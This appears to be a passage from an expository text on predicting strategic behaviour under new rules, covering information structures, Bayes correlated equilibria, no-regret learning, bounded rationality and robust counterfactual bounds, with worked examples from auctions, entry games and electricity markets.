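Now suppose the vendor can see where the inspector is before choosing a place. The vendor's best response to an inspector at the station doesn't depend on how often the inspector goes there, so the arrow from the inspector's strategy to the vendor's disappears. If the city offers the inspector a bonus for visiting the station, the analyst can still use the vendor's old strategy to predict where the vendor will go. Say the vendor went to the market on 90% of the days when the inspector was at the station and 20% of the other days. If the inspector will now be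 at the station 75% of the time, the vendor will be at the market on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5% of days. The analyst can calculate this without knowing the vendor's payoffs, but would need the inspector's payoffs to predict the 75%.

The diagram also shows whether a change comes before or after agents choose their strategies. If the city announces the fine, the vendor and the inspector can both adapt, but if it records visits with a hidden camera and sends one bill at the end of the year, their strategies for that year are already fixed, and replaying the log gives the right total. Bing's random reserves came after advertisers had set their bids, whereas a permanent new reserve would come before they chose their bidding strategies.

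Hammond and colleagues prove that, when agents play best responses, a test based on the arrows alone finds every dependence that the structure of the game allows. Some of those dependences may have no effect in a particular game. In a second-price auction, a bidder's profit depends on the other bids, so the diagram has arrows between the bidders' strategies, yet bidding one's value is optimal whatever the others do. The analyst needs numbers for the payoffs to find out whether an arrow matters, in which direction and how much. The diagram for the vendor's fine, for example, is the same however much the vendor gains by avoiding the inspector, so it can't show how far the inspector would shift toward the station. With payoff numbers, the analyst can also check whether an effect occurs in every equilibrium when there are several.

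## What can be predicted when the analyst does not know what the agents know?

Agents who take the same actions may differ in what they know as well as in what they want. Suppose a vendor comes to an open-air market every day, half the days are wet, and the city plans to charge 1.5 a day for a stall. If the vendor sees a reliable forecast before setting out, coming every day implies that even wet days are profitable. The vendor might earn 3 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one, and would stay home on wet days once the fee applied. If the vendor has no forecast, coming every day implies only that the average day is profitable. The vendor might earn 5 on a dry day and lose 1 on a wet one, and would still come every day because the average of 2 exceeds the fee.

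Knowing the payoffs would not be enough either. A vendor who earns 3 and 1 but has no forecast also averages 2 and would keep coming every day.

An information structure specifies what each agent knows about the state of the world and about the others' knowledge. The methods in earlier sections each assume one. The first-price formula with independent values assumes that bidders know their own values but not their rivals'. The example of two chains deciding where to open assumes that they know each other's profits. The logit models assume that each agent receives a shock that only it observes. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014) relaxes such assumptions in a study of grocery stores and finds that the more restrictive ones can produce qualitatively misleading predictions.

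### Covering every information structure

An analyst can't try every information structure, because a firm may know something about its rival's costs, about what the rival knows of the firm's costs, and so on without end. Bergemann and Morris (2013, 2016) avoided this problem by describing outcomes instead of what the agents know.

Let θ be the state, meaning everything uncertain that affects payoffs, including the agents' types. Let φ(a, θ) be how often the agents take the combination of actions a while the state is θ. Whatever else an agent knows, it knows which action it is taking. So for every agent i, every action aᵢ it takes and every alternative a′ᵢ,

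Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all actions of the others. In words, if we collect all the occasions on which the agent chose aᵢ, it could not have earned more on average by choosing a′ᵢ on all of them. For the vendor who earns 5 or loses 1, the sum is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, compared with zero for staying home. The constraint allows losses on wet days, because the vendor may not have seen them coming.

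Economists call this an obedience constraint. They imagine an adviser who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each agent, and the constraint is that each agent does best by obeying. A distribution φ that satisfies all these constraints is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. This concept extends correlated equilibrium, which Kline and Tamer used for airlines, to games in which agents may be unsure of the state.

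Bergemann and Morris proved that these distributions are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some information structure. If an agent makes the best choice in each situation it can distinguish, its choices are also best on average across those situations. Conversely, if φ satisfies the constraints, an information structure in which each agent learns only its recommended action produces φ.

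Because the constraints are linear in φ, a linear program can search all these outcomes, and a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. An analyst can therefore pool data from markets where agents knew different things or played different equilibria. The methods that estimate choice probabilities first would give wrong results on such pooled data.

### Playing the old and new games together

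Some Bayes correlated equilibria of the new game rely on information the agents can't have had, given how they behaved under the old rules. *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) shows how to exclude these equilibria when the agents' information is the same under both sets of rules.

1. Link the games. Imagine that each agent chooses an action in the old game and one in the new game at the same time, using the same information. Its payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two games, and neither game affects the other.
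2. Require obedience in both. Given both of its own actions, no agent can gain on average by changing either one.
3. Match the log. The part of the joint distribution that concerns the old game must agree with what the analyst observed.
4. Find the range. A linear program finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest among the distributions that remain.

The second step connects the old and new games. If an agent always takes the same action in the old game but would take two different actions in the new one, it must have information that lets it distinguish the two situations, and its old action must have been a good choice in each. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains exactly the predictions consistent with the log and with the agents' information staying the same.

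The paper's first example is a worker deciding whether to take a job. Half of all jobs are good and pay 1 more than staying out of work, and the other half are bad and pay 1 less. In one version of the log, the worker takes 75% of good jobs and 25% of bad ones, for an average payoff of 0.25. The government then adds a subsidy of 0.25 to every job.

The worker's hunch about each job might be right 75% of the time. A job that seems bad then has a 25% chance of being good and pays −0.5 on average, so the subsidy is too small to make the worker take it. The average payoff rises to 0.375. Alternatively, the worker might know the truth about half the jobs and nothing about the others, and toss a coin to decide whether to take those. With the subsidy, the worker does better by taking all of them, and the average payoff rises to 0.4375. Bergemann and colleagues show that these two cases give the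 lowest and highest possible average payoffs with the subsidy.

The log is more informative if the worker's choices are better or worse than this. A worker who always chooses correctly must know which jobs are good, so the only possible average payoff under the subsidy is 0.625. If the worker instead takes good and bad jobs equally often, they must know nothing useful, and the only possible average is 0.25.

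The share of jobs the worker takes is harder to predict than the payoff. It could stay at 50% or rise as high as 83%. It reaches 83% only if the worker knows which third of the rejected jobs are bad and gives each of the others a 37.5% chance of being good, which is just enough to make them worth taking with the subsidy.

These calculations assume that the log records what rejected jobs would have paid, which real logs rarely do. Without that information, the highest possible payoff rises from 0.4375 to 0.5, because every rejected job might have had an even chance of being good. If the new rule were a tax instead of a subsidy, the missing data wouldn't matter, since the worker would still reject those jobs.

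### Two firms that may know each other's costs

With two agents, an analyst can also learn from the log what each knows about the other. In the second example, a firm earns revenue of 3 if it enters a market alone and 1 if both firms enter. Entry costs each firm either 0 or 2, and all four combinations of costs are equally likely. The log here includes the costs, and in it each firm enters exactly when its cost is 0.

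Each firm must therefore know its own cost. A high-cost firm that entered would gain 1 if its rival also had a high cost and stayed out, and lose 1 if the rival had a low cost and entered. These outcomes are equally likely, so the firm is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it knew anything useful about the rival's cost, entry would sometimes be profitable and it would enter. Since it never does, it must know nothing about the rival's cost. We can't tell from the log what low-cost firms know about their rivals, because entering is profitable for them whatever the rival does.

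The table gives the firms' combined average profit, including any fee or subsidy, if their information stays the same.

| Change for each firm that enters | Combined profit |
|---|---|
| Fee of 0.5 | 1.5 |
| No change | 1.5 to 2 |
| Subsidy of 0.5 | 1.83 to 2.33 |

With the fee, there is a single prediction because entry is unprofitable on average for a high-cost firm, while low-cost firms still enter. The prediction would change if the firms could learn each other's costs, because one firm could safely enter alone when both costs were high, and combined profit could be 1.625.

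Combined profit in the log is 2, but the game has other equilibria under the same rules. The firms might both see a coin toss that they have ignored so far, and start using it to decide which of them enters when its cost is high. That firm would break even on average, but its entry would reduce its rival's profit when the rival's cost is low, and combined profit would fall to 1.5. The subsidy could also reduce combined profit, from 2 to 1.83, by drawing in high-cost firms.

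### What the analyst still has to know

In both examples, the analyst knows the payoff of every action in every state and lacks only the agents' knowledge of the state. Bergemann and colleagues describe this assumption as without loss of generality, and an analyst can treat an unknown payoff as part of the state. But the range of predictions then has to cover every payoff that fits the log. In the game between the vendor and the inspector, for example, treating the vendor's gain from avoiding the inspector as part of the state would leave the response to the fine as uncertain as before. The method handles uncertainty about what the agents know, but the analyst still needs another way to learn about their incentives.

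An analyst who knows something about the agents' information can narrow the range by adding constraints. A common assumption is that firms know at least their own costs. For markets where agents can see one another's decisions, *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) proposes the stricter condition that no agent wants to change its action after seeing what the others did. The log in the two-firm example would violate this condition, because when both firms had high costs and stayed out, each would see an empty market and want to enter. The condition suits shops that have competed for years better than firms that must commit before seeing what their rivals do.

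Random variation in payoffs can reveal beliefs directly. With a subsidy of z, the worker takes a job if its chance of being good is at least (1 − z)/2. If workers who are randomly assigned a subsidy of 0.25 take 60% of jobs, they must believe that each of those jobs has at least a 37.5% chance of being good. By repeating this for many subsidies, the analyst can recover the whole distribution of a worker's beliefs, provided the subsidy reveals nothing about the job. Bergemann and colleagues show that for a single agent, this distribution contains all the information needed for prediction.

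### Should the information stay fixed?

New rules can change what agents know. A sealed-bid auction hides rivals' bids until the end, whereas an open one reveals them along the way, and a privacy law may prevent a seller from using what it knows about customers. If information can change in any way, the old and new games share only the distribution of states, and the range of predictions widens. An intermediate assumption is that agents keep what they knew and may learn more. For the worker and the subsidy of 0.25, the three assumptions give these ranges:

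| Worker's information under the subsidy | Average payoff | Share of jobs taken |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 50% to 83% |
| At least as much as before | 0.375 to 0.625 | 30% to 83% |
| Anything | 0.25 to 0.625 | 20% to 100% |

If the log covers two sets of rules, the analyst can test whether the agents' information stayed the same. Bergemann and colleagues show that a common information structure can explain both sets of outcomes only if some Bayes correlated equilibrium of the linked game matches both, which a linear program can check. Passing this test does not show that information will stay the same the next time the rules change.

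In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2020 working paper, published in 2023), Magnolfi and Roncoroni compared fixed and changing information in the Italian supermarket industry. They modelled entry by cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups, and assumed that each player knows its own profits but may know any amount about the others'. They described payoffs with a few unknown parameters and kept every set of values that fit the data.

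These payoff estimates depended on what the supermarket groups were assumed to know about their rivals. If groups know exactly what their rivals will do, any group that shares a market must find it profitable despite the competition. If rivals can surprise them, some of those entries may have been mistakes, and competition could reduce profits much more. Magnolfi and Roncoroni ruled out such large effects when they assumed complete information, but could not rule them out under weak assumptions about information.

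They then predicted the effect of removing the large mall from eight small markets that had no supermarket. The model with complete information predicted that at least two of the three groups would be more likely to enter. With weak assumptions, the number of entrants could rise or fall. When they also held information fixed, the highest possible number of entrants fell in most of the eight markets, so removing the mall might leave fewer supermarkets.

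At the best-fitting payoff estimates, fixing the information narrowed the ranges by 20% on average and by more than 60% in the best case. Even with information fixed, using a single set of payoffs instead of all those that fit the data narrowed the ranges by only about 40%. The rest of the width came from uncertainty about what the groups knew and which equilibria they would play, so better data on profits would remove only part of it.

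The ranges can be much wider in auctions. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, asked what Bing would earn from a first-price auction for its top advertising slot. They studied the two highest bidders for each of 13 search keywords. They assumed that advertisers know what a click is worth to them, but allowed the advertisers' other information to change with the auction format. Allowing for this change is a reasonable precaution because advertisers rely partly on the platform's reports about past prices and clicks.

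With bids scaled from 0 to 10, predicted revenue was between 3.84 and 5.19 for one keyword and between 0.01 and 10.00, almost every possible amount, for another. The median range was 3.9 wide, including sampling error. Syrgkanis and colleagues describe how to add the constraints that hold information fixed, but these figures don't use them. For most of the keywords, the ranges are too wide for the platform to learn much about what it would earn.

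### When agents pay for information

Allowing agents' information to change in any way is very cautious, because agents usually have reasons for what they learn. An airline considering a new route can commission a study of demand, and it will spend more on the study if a mistake would be expensive. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) models this choice for two firms deciding whether to enter a market without knowing exactly how profitable it will be.

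Each firm chooses how precise its information will be and pays λ per unit of mutual information, which is the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty. If a market is equally likely to be good or bad, a signal that is right 60% of the time contains 0.020 units, and one that is right 80% of the time contains 0.193. The firm never pays for details that wouldn't affect its decision, so it buys only a recommendation to enter or stay out.

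Let v(θ) be the profit from entering in state θ, averaged over what the rival might do, and let p be how often the firm enters overall. With the best choice of information, it enters in state θ with probability

p e^(v(θ)/λ) / (p e^(v(θ)/λ) + 1 − p).

This is the logit formula with an adjustment for how often the firm enters overall. In equilibrium, each firm also has correct beliefs about how often its rival enters.

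A worker who buys information at a cost of λ = 0.91 per unit would take 75% of good jobs and 25% of bad ones, as in the log. With the subsidy of 0.25, bad jobs cost the worker less, so the worker has less reason to avoid them and buys about 27% less information. The worker then makes the right choice, taking a good job or refusing a bad one, only 69% of the time, down from 75%. The share of jobs taken rises from 50% to 72%. If the worker had kept the old information, a hunch that is right 75% of the time, the share would have stayed at 50%.

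The average payoff in this case is 0.370 before subtracting the cost of information. That is slightly below 0.375, the lowest value possible with fixed information, because the worker now chooses to know less. An analyst who held information fixed, or assumed that agents never know less than before, would have excluded the correct answer.

This approach gives a more specific prediction, but the analyst must assume a particular formula for the cost of information. It has the same scale problem as the logit model, with λ in place of τ, and it also needs an exclusion restriction to separate a firm's own profitability from the effect of its rival.

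Jeong applied the model to 7,882 US airline markets in 2010, treating low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the second. The low-cost carriers bought 0.036 units of information per market on average, and the others bought 0.054. If a market is equally likely to be good or bad, these amounts correspond to signals that are right about 63% and 66% of the time. Jeong suggests that low-cost carriers buy less because their business model emphasises low costs.

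The model with costly information fit the data better than one in which airlines know their own profits exactly. Many estimates were about four times as large in the second model, which may mostly reflect a difference in units. But the relative sizes also differed. The harm that a low-cost rival does to the other airlines, relative to the benefit of already serving many routes from the same airports, was more than twice as large in the model with costly information. The two models could therefore give different predictions of how those airlines would respond to a rule that kept low-cost carriers out, but Jeong doesn't use them to predict the effects of new rules.

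## What if the agents are still learning or do not play an equilibrium?

Agents need time to work out how to act on what they know, and the records often include this period. In a newly opened market, nobody has past results to go by. A hotel chain that builds in a few towns a year gets little practice. Automated bidders get plenty, but the competition they face keeps changing. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, by Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, points out that online advertisers receive only partial feedback and don't see their rivals, whose number and identity change from one auction to the next.

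If agents are still learning or do not play an equilibrium, an analyst who assumes equilibrium will mistake their experiments and errors for preferences. Without that assumption, the analyst needs a weaker one about how actions relate to payoffs under the old rules, and a way to predict how agents will behave under the new rules. Researchers have made more progress on the first.

### Low regret over time

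Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each bidder does almost as well over time as it would have done with the best single fixed bid. Let bₜ be the bid in period t, and let uₜ(b) be what a bid of b would have earned against the rivals' actual bids in that period. A bidder's average regret over T periods is the largest value, over all fixed bids b′, of

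(1/T) Σ [uₜ(b′) − uₜ(bₜ)].

Many learning algorithms push average regret toward zero without any information about the rivals' payoffs. Unlike an ε-equilibrium, low average regret allows behaviour to keep changing.

Suppose an advertiser values a click at v. Using b′ throughout would have changed its average number of clicks by ΔP(b′) and its average cost by ΔC(b′). Its regret is at most ε if

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

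The analyst can calculate both changes by replaying the logged auctions. Replay is legitimate here, because regret holds the rivals' bids fixed by definition.

In the earlier example, the top advertising slot brings 150 clicks a day for $210, the middle one 100 clicks for $100, and the bottom one 60 clicks for $42. An advertiser content with the middle slot had to value a click at between $1.45 and $2.20. An advertiser who is still experimenting might instead spend half its days in the top slot and half in the bottom one, averaging 105 clicks a day for $126. Staying in the top slot would have brought 45 more clicks for another $84, so its value per click, v, is at most (84 + ε)/45. Staying in the middle would have lost 5 clicks and saved $26, so v is at least (26 − ε)/5. Staying at the bottom would have lost 45 clicks and saved $84, so v is at least (84 − ε)/45.

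| Regret allowed per day | Values of a click that fit |
|---|---|
| Less than $15 | None |
| $15 | $2.20 |
| $16 | $2.00 to $2.22 |
| $20 | $1.42 to $2.31 |
| $30 | $1.20 to $2.53 |

On a graph with v on the horizontal axis and ε on the vertical, each inequality allows the points on one side of a straight line. The pairs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set. Its lowest point gives the value per click at which the advertiser's regret is smallest, here $15.00 a day at a value of $2.20. But the lower edge of the set rises slowly to the left of that point. An advertiser who valued a click at $1.45 would have had a regret of $18.75 a day, only $3.75 more. To narrow the range of values, the analyst has to judge how much regret is plausible.

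Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine Bing accounts in one industry over a week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each listing, they picked the value that made regret smallest relative to the profit from the best fixed bid. In a typical account, about 30% of listings had practically no regret, and regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of that profit. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values. They suggest that the listings with high regret were still learning. The high regret could also arise because the value of a click changed during the week, though the method assumes it did not. The true regrets could be larger than these estimates, since the method chooses the value that minimizes relative regret.

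In a laboratory auction with known values, Nisan and Noti (2016) found that estimates of this kind were at least as accurate as those that assume equilibrium. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) improves on them by averaging over all candidate values, with more weight on those that imply less regret. In the example, this would tend to pull the estimate below $2.20, because regret rises more slowly below that value than above it.

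Regulators could use the same sets to check pricing algorithms for collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) extends the method to sellers with unknown costs and to logs that don't record how much would have sold at other prices. Under the audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a seller passes if its regret would vanish at even one plausible cost, whereas predicting the effects of a new rule requires considering every cost that fits the records.

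Methods that start from equilibrium can also use regret to tolerate noise. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) chooses the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could gain by deviating from the observed actions. In simulated competition between producers, its estimates stayed accurate with noisy data, while those from an earlier method did not.

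### What low regret predicts

*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach beyond auctions. It proves that agents' regrets vanish exactly when their average behaviour approaches the set of Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by replacing any one of its actions with another. The coarse version requires only that an agent of a given type can't gain by replacing all its actions with a single fixed one. This condition is weaker, so predictions based on it are at least as wide.

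Lomys and Magnolfi used these conditions to estimate the costs of large sellers of used smartphones on the marketplace Swappa. They found average markups of $21 to $51 per phone, well below those of a centralised reseller. An analyst could apply the same conditions to new rules and calculate the range of long-run averages they allow, though the width of that range depends on the game.

If the inspector cares only about being in the same place as the vendor, low regret is enough to predict their long-run averages. Their incentives then match those of a zero-sum game, in which low-regret play averages out to the equilibrium frequencies. With k = 1 and a fine of 0.5, the inspector will therefore spend about 75% of days at the station. The two may still respond to each other in a pattern that makes individual days predictable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that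 learning does not in general converge quickly to independent randomisation.

The two chains are harder to predict. Suppose they decide each week whether to open a market stall. As before, A earns 0.6 if it opens alone, B earns 0.4 if it opens alone, and each earns 1 less if both open. A could open every week and B never, or the reverse, or they could alternate. Neither chain would have any regret in any of these cases, so low regret allows A to open in any share of the weeks, from none to all.

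To predict a path through time, the analyst also needs to know how agents revise their actions. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimate this together with the value of a click. In their main model, an advertiser raises its bid if a slightly higher bid would have earned more in the last period, and lowers it if a slightly lower one would have:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η × (change in profit per unit increase in the bid).

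The number η measures how strongly the advertiser reacts. They estimated both numbers for each of several thousand Bing advertisers, then predicted a later series of hourly bids. In a second test, they trained the models on night bids and predicted daytime bids, using days when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid. The two columns cover series of different lengths, so errors should only be compared within a column.

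| Prediction method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning, as in the formula | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest trained on past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Neural network trained on past bids | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The model of gradual learning did best when conditions changed, but this is weak evidence that it would do best under new rules, because the auction's rules were the same by day and by night. The model also received hourly updates on what each bid would cost and how many clicks it would bring. An analyst forecasting a new auction format wouldn't have this information, because it depends on how everyone bids in that format. The updates may explain much of the model's advantage. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar information, its error in the night-to-day test fell to only slightly above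 the learning model's.

Predictions also improved when advertisers were modeled as caring about how visible their ads were as well as about profit. Some apparent regret may therefore arise because the analyst has assumed the wrong payoffs.

### Paying agents to reveal their payoffs

An analyst who can pay the agents doesn't need to know how they learn. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that they have low regret. A learning agent responds to its whole history, including earlier payments, and may switch actions late, so the analyst can't infer its payoffs just by raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it.

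Their method instead keeps lowering the payment for actions the agent favours and raising it for the others. If the market is worth 2 more than the station to the vendor, the payment for going to the station ends up averaging 2 more than the payment for going to the market. This works for any low-regret algorithm, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. With several agents, the analyst also sends signals that separate one agent's learning problem from another's.

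*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages, in which the analyst sees only how each round turned out. The analyst then uses payments and recommendations to steer the agents toward a chosen equilibrium, and the average payment shrinks toward zero over time. A platform that can do this could choose among outcomes instead of predicting which one would occur. But both methods require agents to have low regret separately for each signal they receive. A developer can build a program that meets this requirement, but people may apply what they learned under one signal to another.

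### Noisy choices

Quantal response models assume that agents are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one. Unless the analyst restricts the errors, such a model can fit any behaviour, so a log from one game contains no information about payoffs, as Haile and colleagues point out.

To predict behaviour under new rules, the analyst has to assume that the errors stay the same when the rules change. This assumption can be tested because it implies that if a rule change raises the expected payoff of one action and leaves those of the others unchanged, agents will choose that action at least as often as before.

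Experiments give reasons to doubt that the error distribution stays fixed. Haile and colleagues cite work by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and other studies in which the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. Suppose the market is better for the vendor by τ, the spread of the errors, so the vendor goes there 73% of the time. If practice halves τ, the share rises to 88% with no change in rules or payoffs. An analyst comparing the log before and after a reform could wrongly attribute that increase to the reform.

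### Limited strategic reasoning

Some agents make systematic rather than random mistakes. In the Texas electricity market, which opened in 2001, power companies submitted offers to adjust their output at short notice. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) compares these offers with the most profitable ones in 99 auctions during the market's second year. One large company's offers came very close, while a small company with nearly 400 megawatts available offered only 35, at high prices. Apart from the largest company, Reliant, none earned more than half of what it could have from strategic bidding.

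The researchers could see these mistakes because they had data on each plant's fuel, efficiency and other costs. Without such data, an offer of $50 could come from a company with a cost of $45 that adds the best markup of $5, or from one with a cost of $40 that adds $10, which is too much. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would infer a cost of $45 in both cases.

Hortaçsu and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy to explain the differences. Level-0 companies ignore strategy. Level-1 companies respond as if all their rivals were level 0, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. Larger companies reasoned at higher levels, and managers' education also mattered.

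The model makes it easy to predict the effects of new rules because each level responds only to lower ones, so the analyst can solve the new game one level at a time and get a single answer. Hortaçsu and colleagues predicted that raising the least strategic companies to the median level would make the market 9–16% more efficient, because their cheap plants would run more often. They also predicted that a merger between a small company and a large one could have the same benefit if the large company took over the bidding. If a medium-sized company merged with a large one, they found that the loss of competition would outweigh this gain.

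In a test on a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, the model was estimated without data from the outage and still predicted profits better than a model in which every company makes its best response. This is encouraging evidence that it can predict the effects of a change in supply under the same auction rules. For a new auction format, the analyst would have to decide what a level-0 company does and assume that the other companies reason as deeply as before.

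### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

Firms may also respond sensibly to wrong beliefs. Suppose a shop's payoff from opening, in units of τ, is 2 if it opens alone and 3 less if its rival opens too. Its log-odds of opening are then 2 − 3p, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival opening. The rival opens in 80% of towns near its warehouse and 20% of towns far from it, but the shop expects 60% and 40%. The shop's log-odds are therefore 0.2 near the warehouse and 0.8 far from it.

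An analyst who assumes correct beliefs sees the shop's log-odds of opening fall by 0.6 as the rival's frequency rises by 60 percentage points. The analyst concludes that opening alone is worth 1 and that a rival reduces this by 1, which is a third of the rival's true effect. If new rules bar the rival, the shop will open in 88% of towns, but the analyst will predict 73%.

Towns at a middling distance can be used to test whether the shop's beliefs are correct. If they are, and the rival opens in 50% of these towns, the shop's log-odds there should be halfway between the other two. A different figure would reveal mistaken beliefs. But if the shop expects the rival to open in 50% of these towns, its mistakes elsewhere would not show up, because they shrink all the differences between towns by the same proportion.

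As Liu and Lin note, exclusion restrictions can identify parts of beliefs as well as payoffs. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) showed how this works in dynamic games. The analyst needs a variable that directly affects only the rival, and two situations in which the firm's beliefs are known. In the example, an analyst who knew the shop's beliefs both near the warehouse and far from it could work out its payoffs, and then use them to infer its beliefs elsewhere from its choices. Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied the method to retail chains, assuming that each chain correctly predicts its competitor's behaviour close to the competitor's existing stores. They found that beliefs were biased and that assuming correct beliefs substantially understates the effect of competition, as in the example.

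### Where learning leads, and how fast

Even a correct model of learning under the old rules doesn't settle where agents will end up under new ones, because that can also depend on the expectations they start with. In the example of the two market stalls, each chain might expect its rival to open as often as it has in the past. If both start by expecting 50%, A expects to earn 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and opens, while B expects to lose 0.1 and stays out. Each further week reinforces these choices. But if B opened more often under the old rules, A might expect B to open 70% of the time, and B might expect A to open 30% of the time. Then, with the same payoffs and the same way of learning, A stays out and B opens and keeps the market.

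The analyst could take these starting expectations from the log, but would have to assume that the chains consider their old experience relevant. A chain that treats the reform as a fresh start might begin with quite different expectations. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* (2023) points out that in auctions, too, finding an equilibrium does not show whether natural ways of learning would reach it.

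How fast agents learn can matter as much as what they eventually learn to do. In the two-bidder auction, switching to second-price rules gives revenue of 1/6 at first and 1/3 once bidders have adjusted. If bidders close 10% of the gap between their bids and their values each week, revenue reaches 0.275 after ten weeks. If they close 1% a week, it reaches only 0.183. In both cases, a seller who judged the new format after ten weeks would think it worse than the old one, although the two formats would eventually raise the same revenue.

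Companies in electricity markets have been slow to adjust. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that Texas companies offered essentially the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first, after thousands of hourly auctions. An earlier study by Hortaçsu and Puller, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, reported that smaller companies did move closer to the theoretical benchmark over time. It also found that companies with more money at stake bid more strategically, so small companies may have learned slowly partly because they had less to gain.

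Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018) followed a new British electricity market for six years. Companies sold frequency response, the service of adjusting output at short notice to keep the grid stable. The companies began with little idea of demand or how their rivals would behave. Prices took years to settle at a level consistent with equilibrium, and until then models of learning predicted the companies' behaviour better than an equilibrium model did. An equilibrium forecast made when the market opened would have been of little use for setting the first year's budget, even if it correctly predicted where prices would settle.

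## How far do predictions move if agents or the model are slightly off?

Even experienced bidders may miss the best bid slightly, and an analyst's formula for their payoffs is never exactly right. Peysakhovich and colleagues developed robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction (RMAC) to measure how much such errors could change a prediction. The analyst chooses a small number ε and lets every agent fall short of its best expected payoff by up to ε, under both the old and the new rules. RMAC then searches for the lowest and highest predictions that remain possible.

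### A player for each logged action

The method turns the prediction problem into a fictitious game, the revelation game, in which each logged action becomes a player. In the running example, a logged first-price bid of 0.3 becomes a player who reports a type (its value for the item) and a bid for the new second-price auction.

Each player has a regret in each game. Its old-game regret is how much a bidder of the reported type could have gained by replacing the logged bid with the best one, given the other logged bids. Its new-game regret is how much that bidder could gain by changing its new bid, given the other players' new bids. The player tries to minimise the larger of the two:

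loss = max{old-game regret, new-game regret}.

The player with the logged bid of 0.3 can reach a loss of zero by reporting a value of 0.6 and, if the others bid their values, bidding 0.6 in the new auction. If it reports a value of 0.7 instead, its best first-price bid would have been 0.35, with an expected profit of 0.245, compared with 0.240 from the logged bid. Its loss is then at least 0.005, whatever it bids in the new auction. The loss has to be based on regret because a player that maximised profit would report the highest possible value.

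In an exact equilibrium of the revelation game, every player's loss is zero. The reported types then explain the logged actions perfectly, and the new actions form an equilibrium under the new rules. The standard assumptions allow only one distribution of types and one new equilibrium, so the revelation game has a single equilibrium, which gives the same prediction as the three-step procedure.

In an ε-equilibrium, each player's loss can be as high as ε, so many combinations of types and new actions are possible. RMAC's pessimistic and optimistic predictions are the lowest and highest values of revenue, or whatever else the analyst wants to predict, across these combinations.

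The same ε can also allow for small errors in the payoffs. Suppose the analyst's payoffs are never off by more than 0.005. The agent's chosen action can then look up to 0.005 worse than it is, and an alternative up to 0.005 better, so agents who are in exact equilibrium will appear to have a regret of at most 0.01. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly used ε-equilibria to approximate equilibria of slightly perturbed games.

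### Why small losses allow large changes in revenue

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction faces one rival whose bids are spread evenly over [0, 1]. If the bidder bids Δ less than its value, the result changes only when the rival's bid falls in the gap, which happens with probability Δ. The bidder then misses an average profit of Δ/2, so underbidding lowers its expected profit by Δ²/2. But if both bidders underbid by Δ, the price falls by about Δ in every auction.

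A small mistake therefore costs each bidder much less than it costs the seller. If bidders can lose up to ε, they can underbid by √(2ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.14, compared with the seller's expected revenue of only 0.33.

Mistakes under the old rules also affect the prediction. In the first-price auction, a bidder with value v who bids b expects a profit of 2b(v − b). If it bids Δ above or below v/2, its expected profit is

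v²/2 − 2Δ²,

so the mistake costs 2Δ², four times as much as in the second-price auction. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows first-price bids to be off by only 0.07. But the analyst doubles each bid to infer a value, so the inferred values can still be off by 0.14. In a longer version of the paper, Peysakhovich and colleagues use Δ²/2 for both formats. This understates the cost of a mistake in the first-price auction, but their conclusion that inferred values and new bids can shift by similar amounts is correct for this example.

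In the pessimistic case, bidders bid too much under the old rules, so their true values are lower than they appear, and bid too little under the new rules. The table shows the revenue ranges if every value and every new bid can shift by √(2ε) while staying between 0 and 1.

| ε | Shift in values and in bids | Revenue, second price, no reserve | Revenue, second price, reserve 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
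| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.59 |

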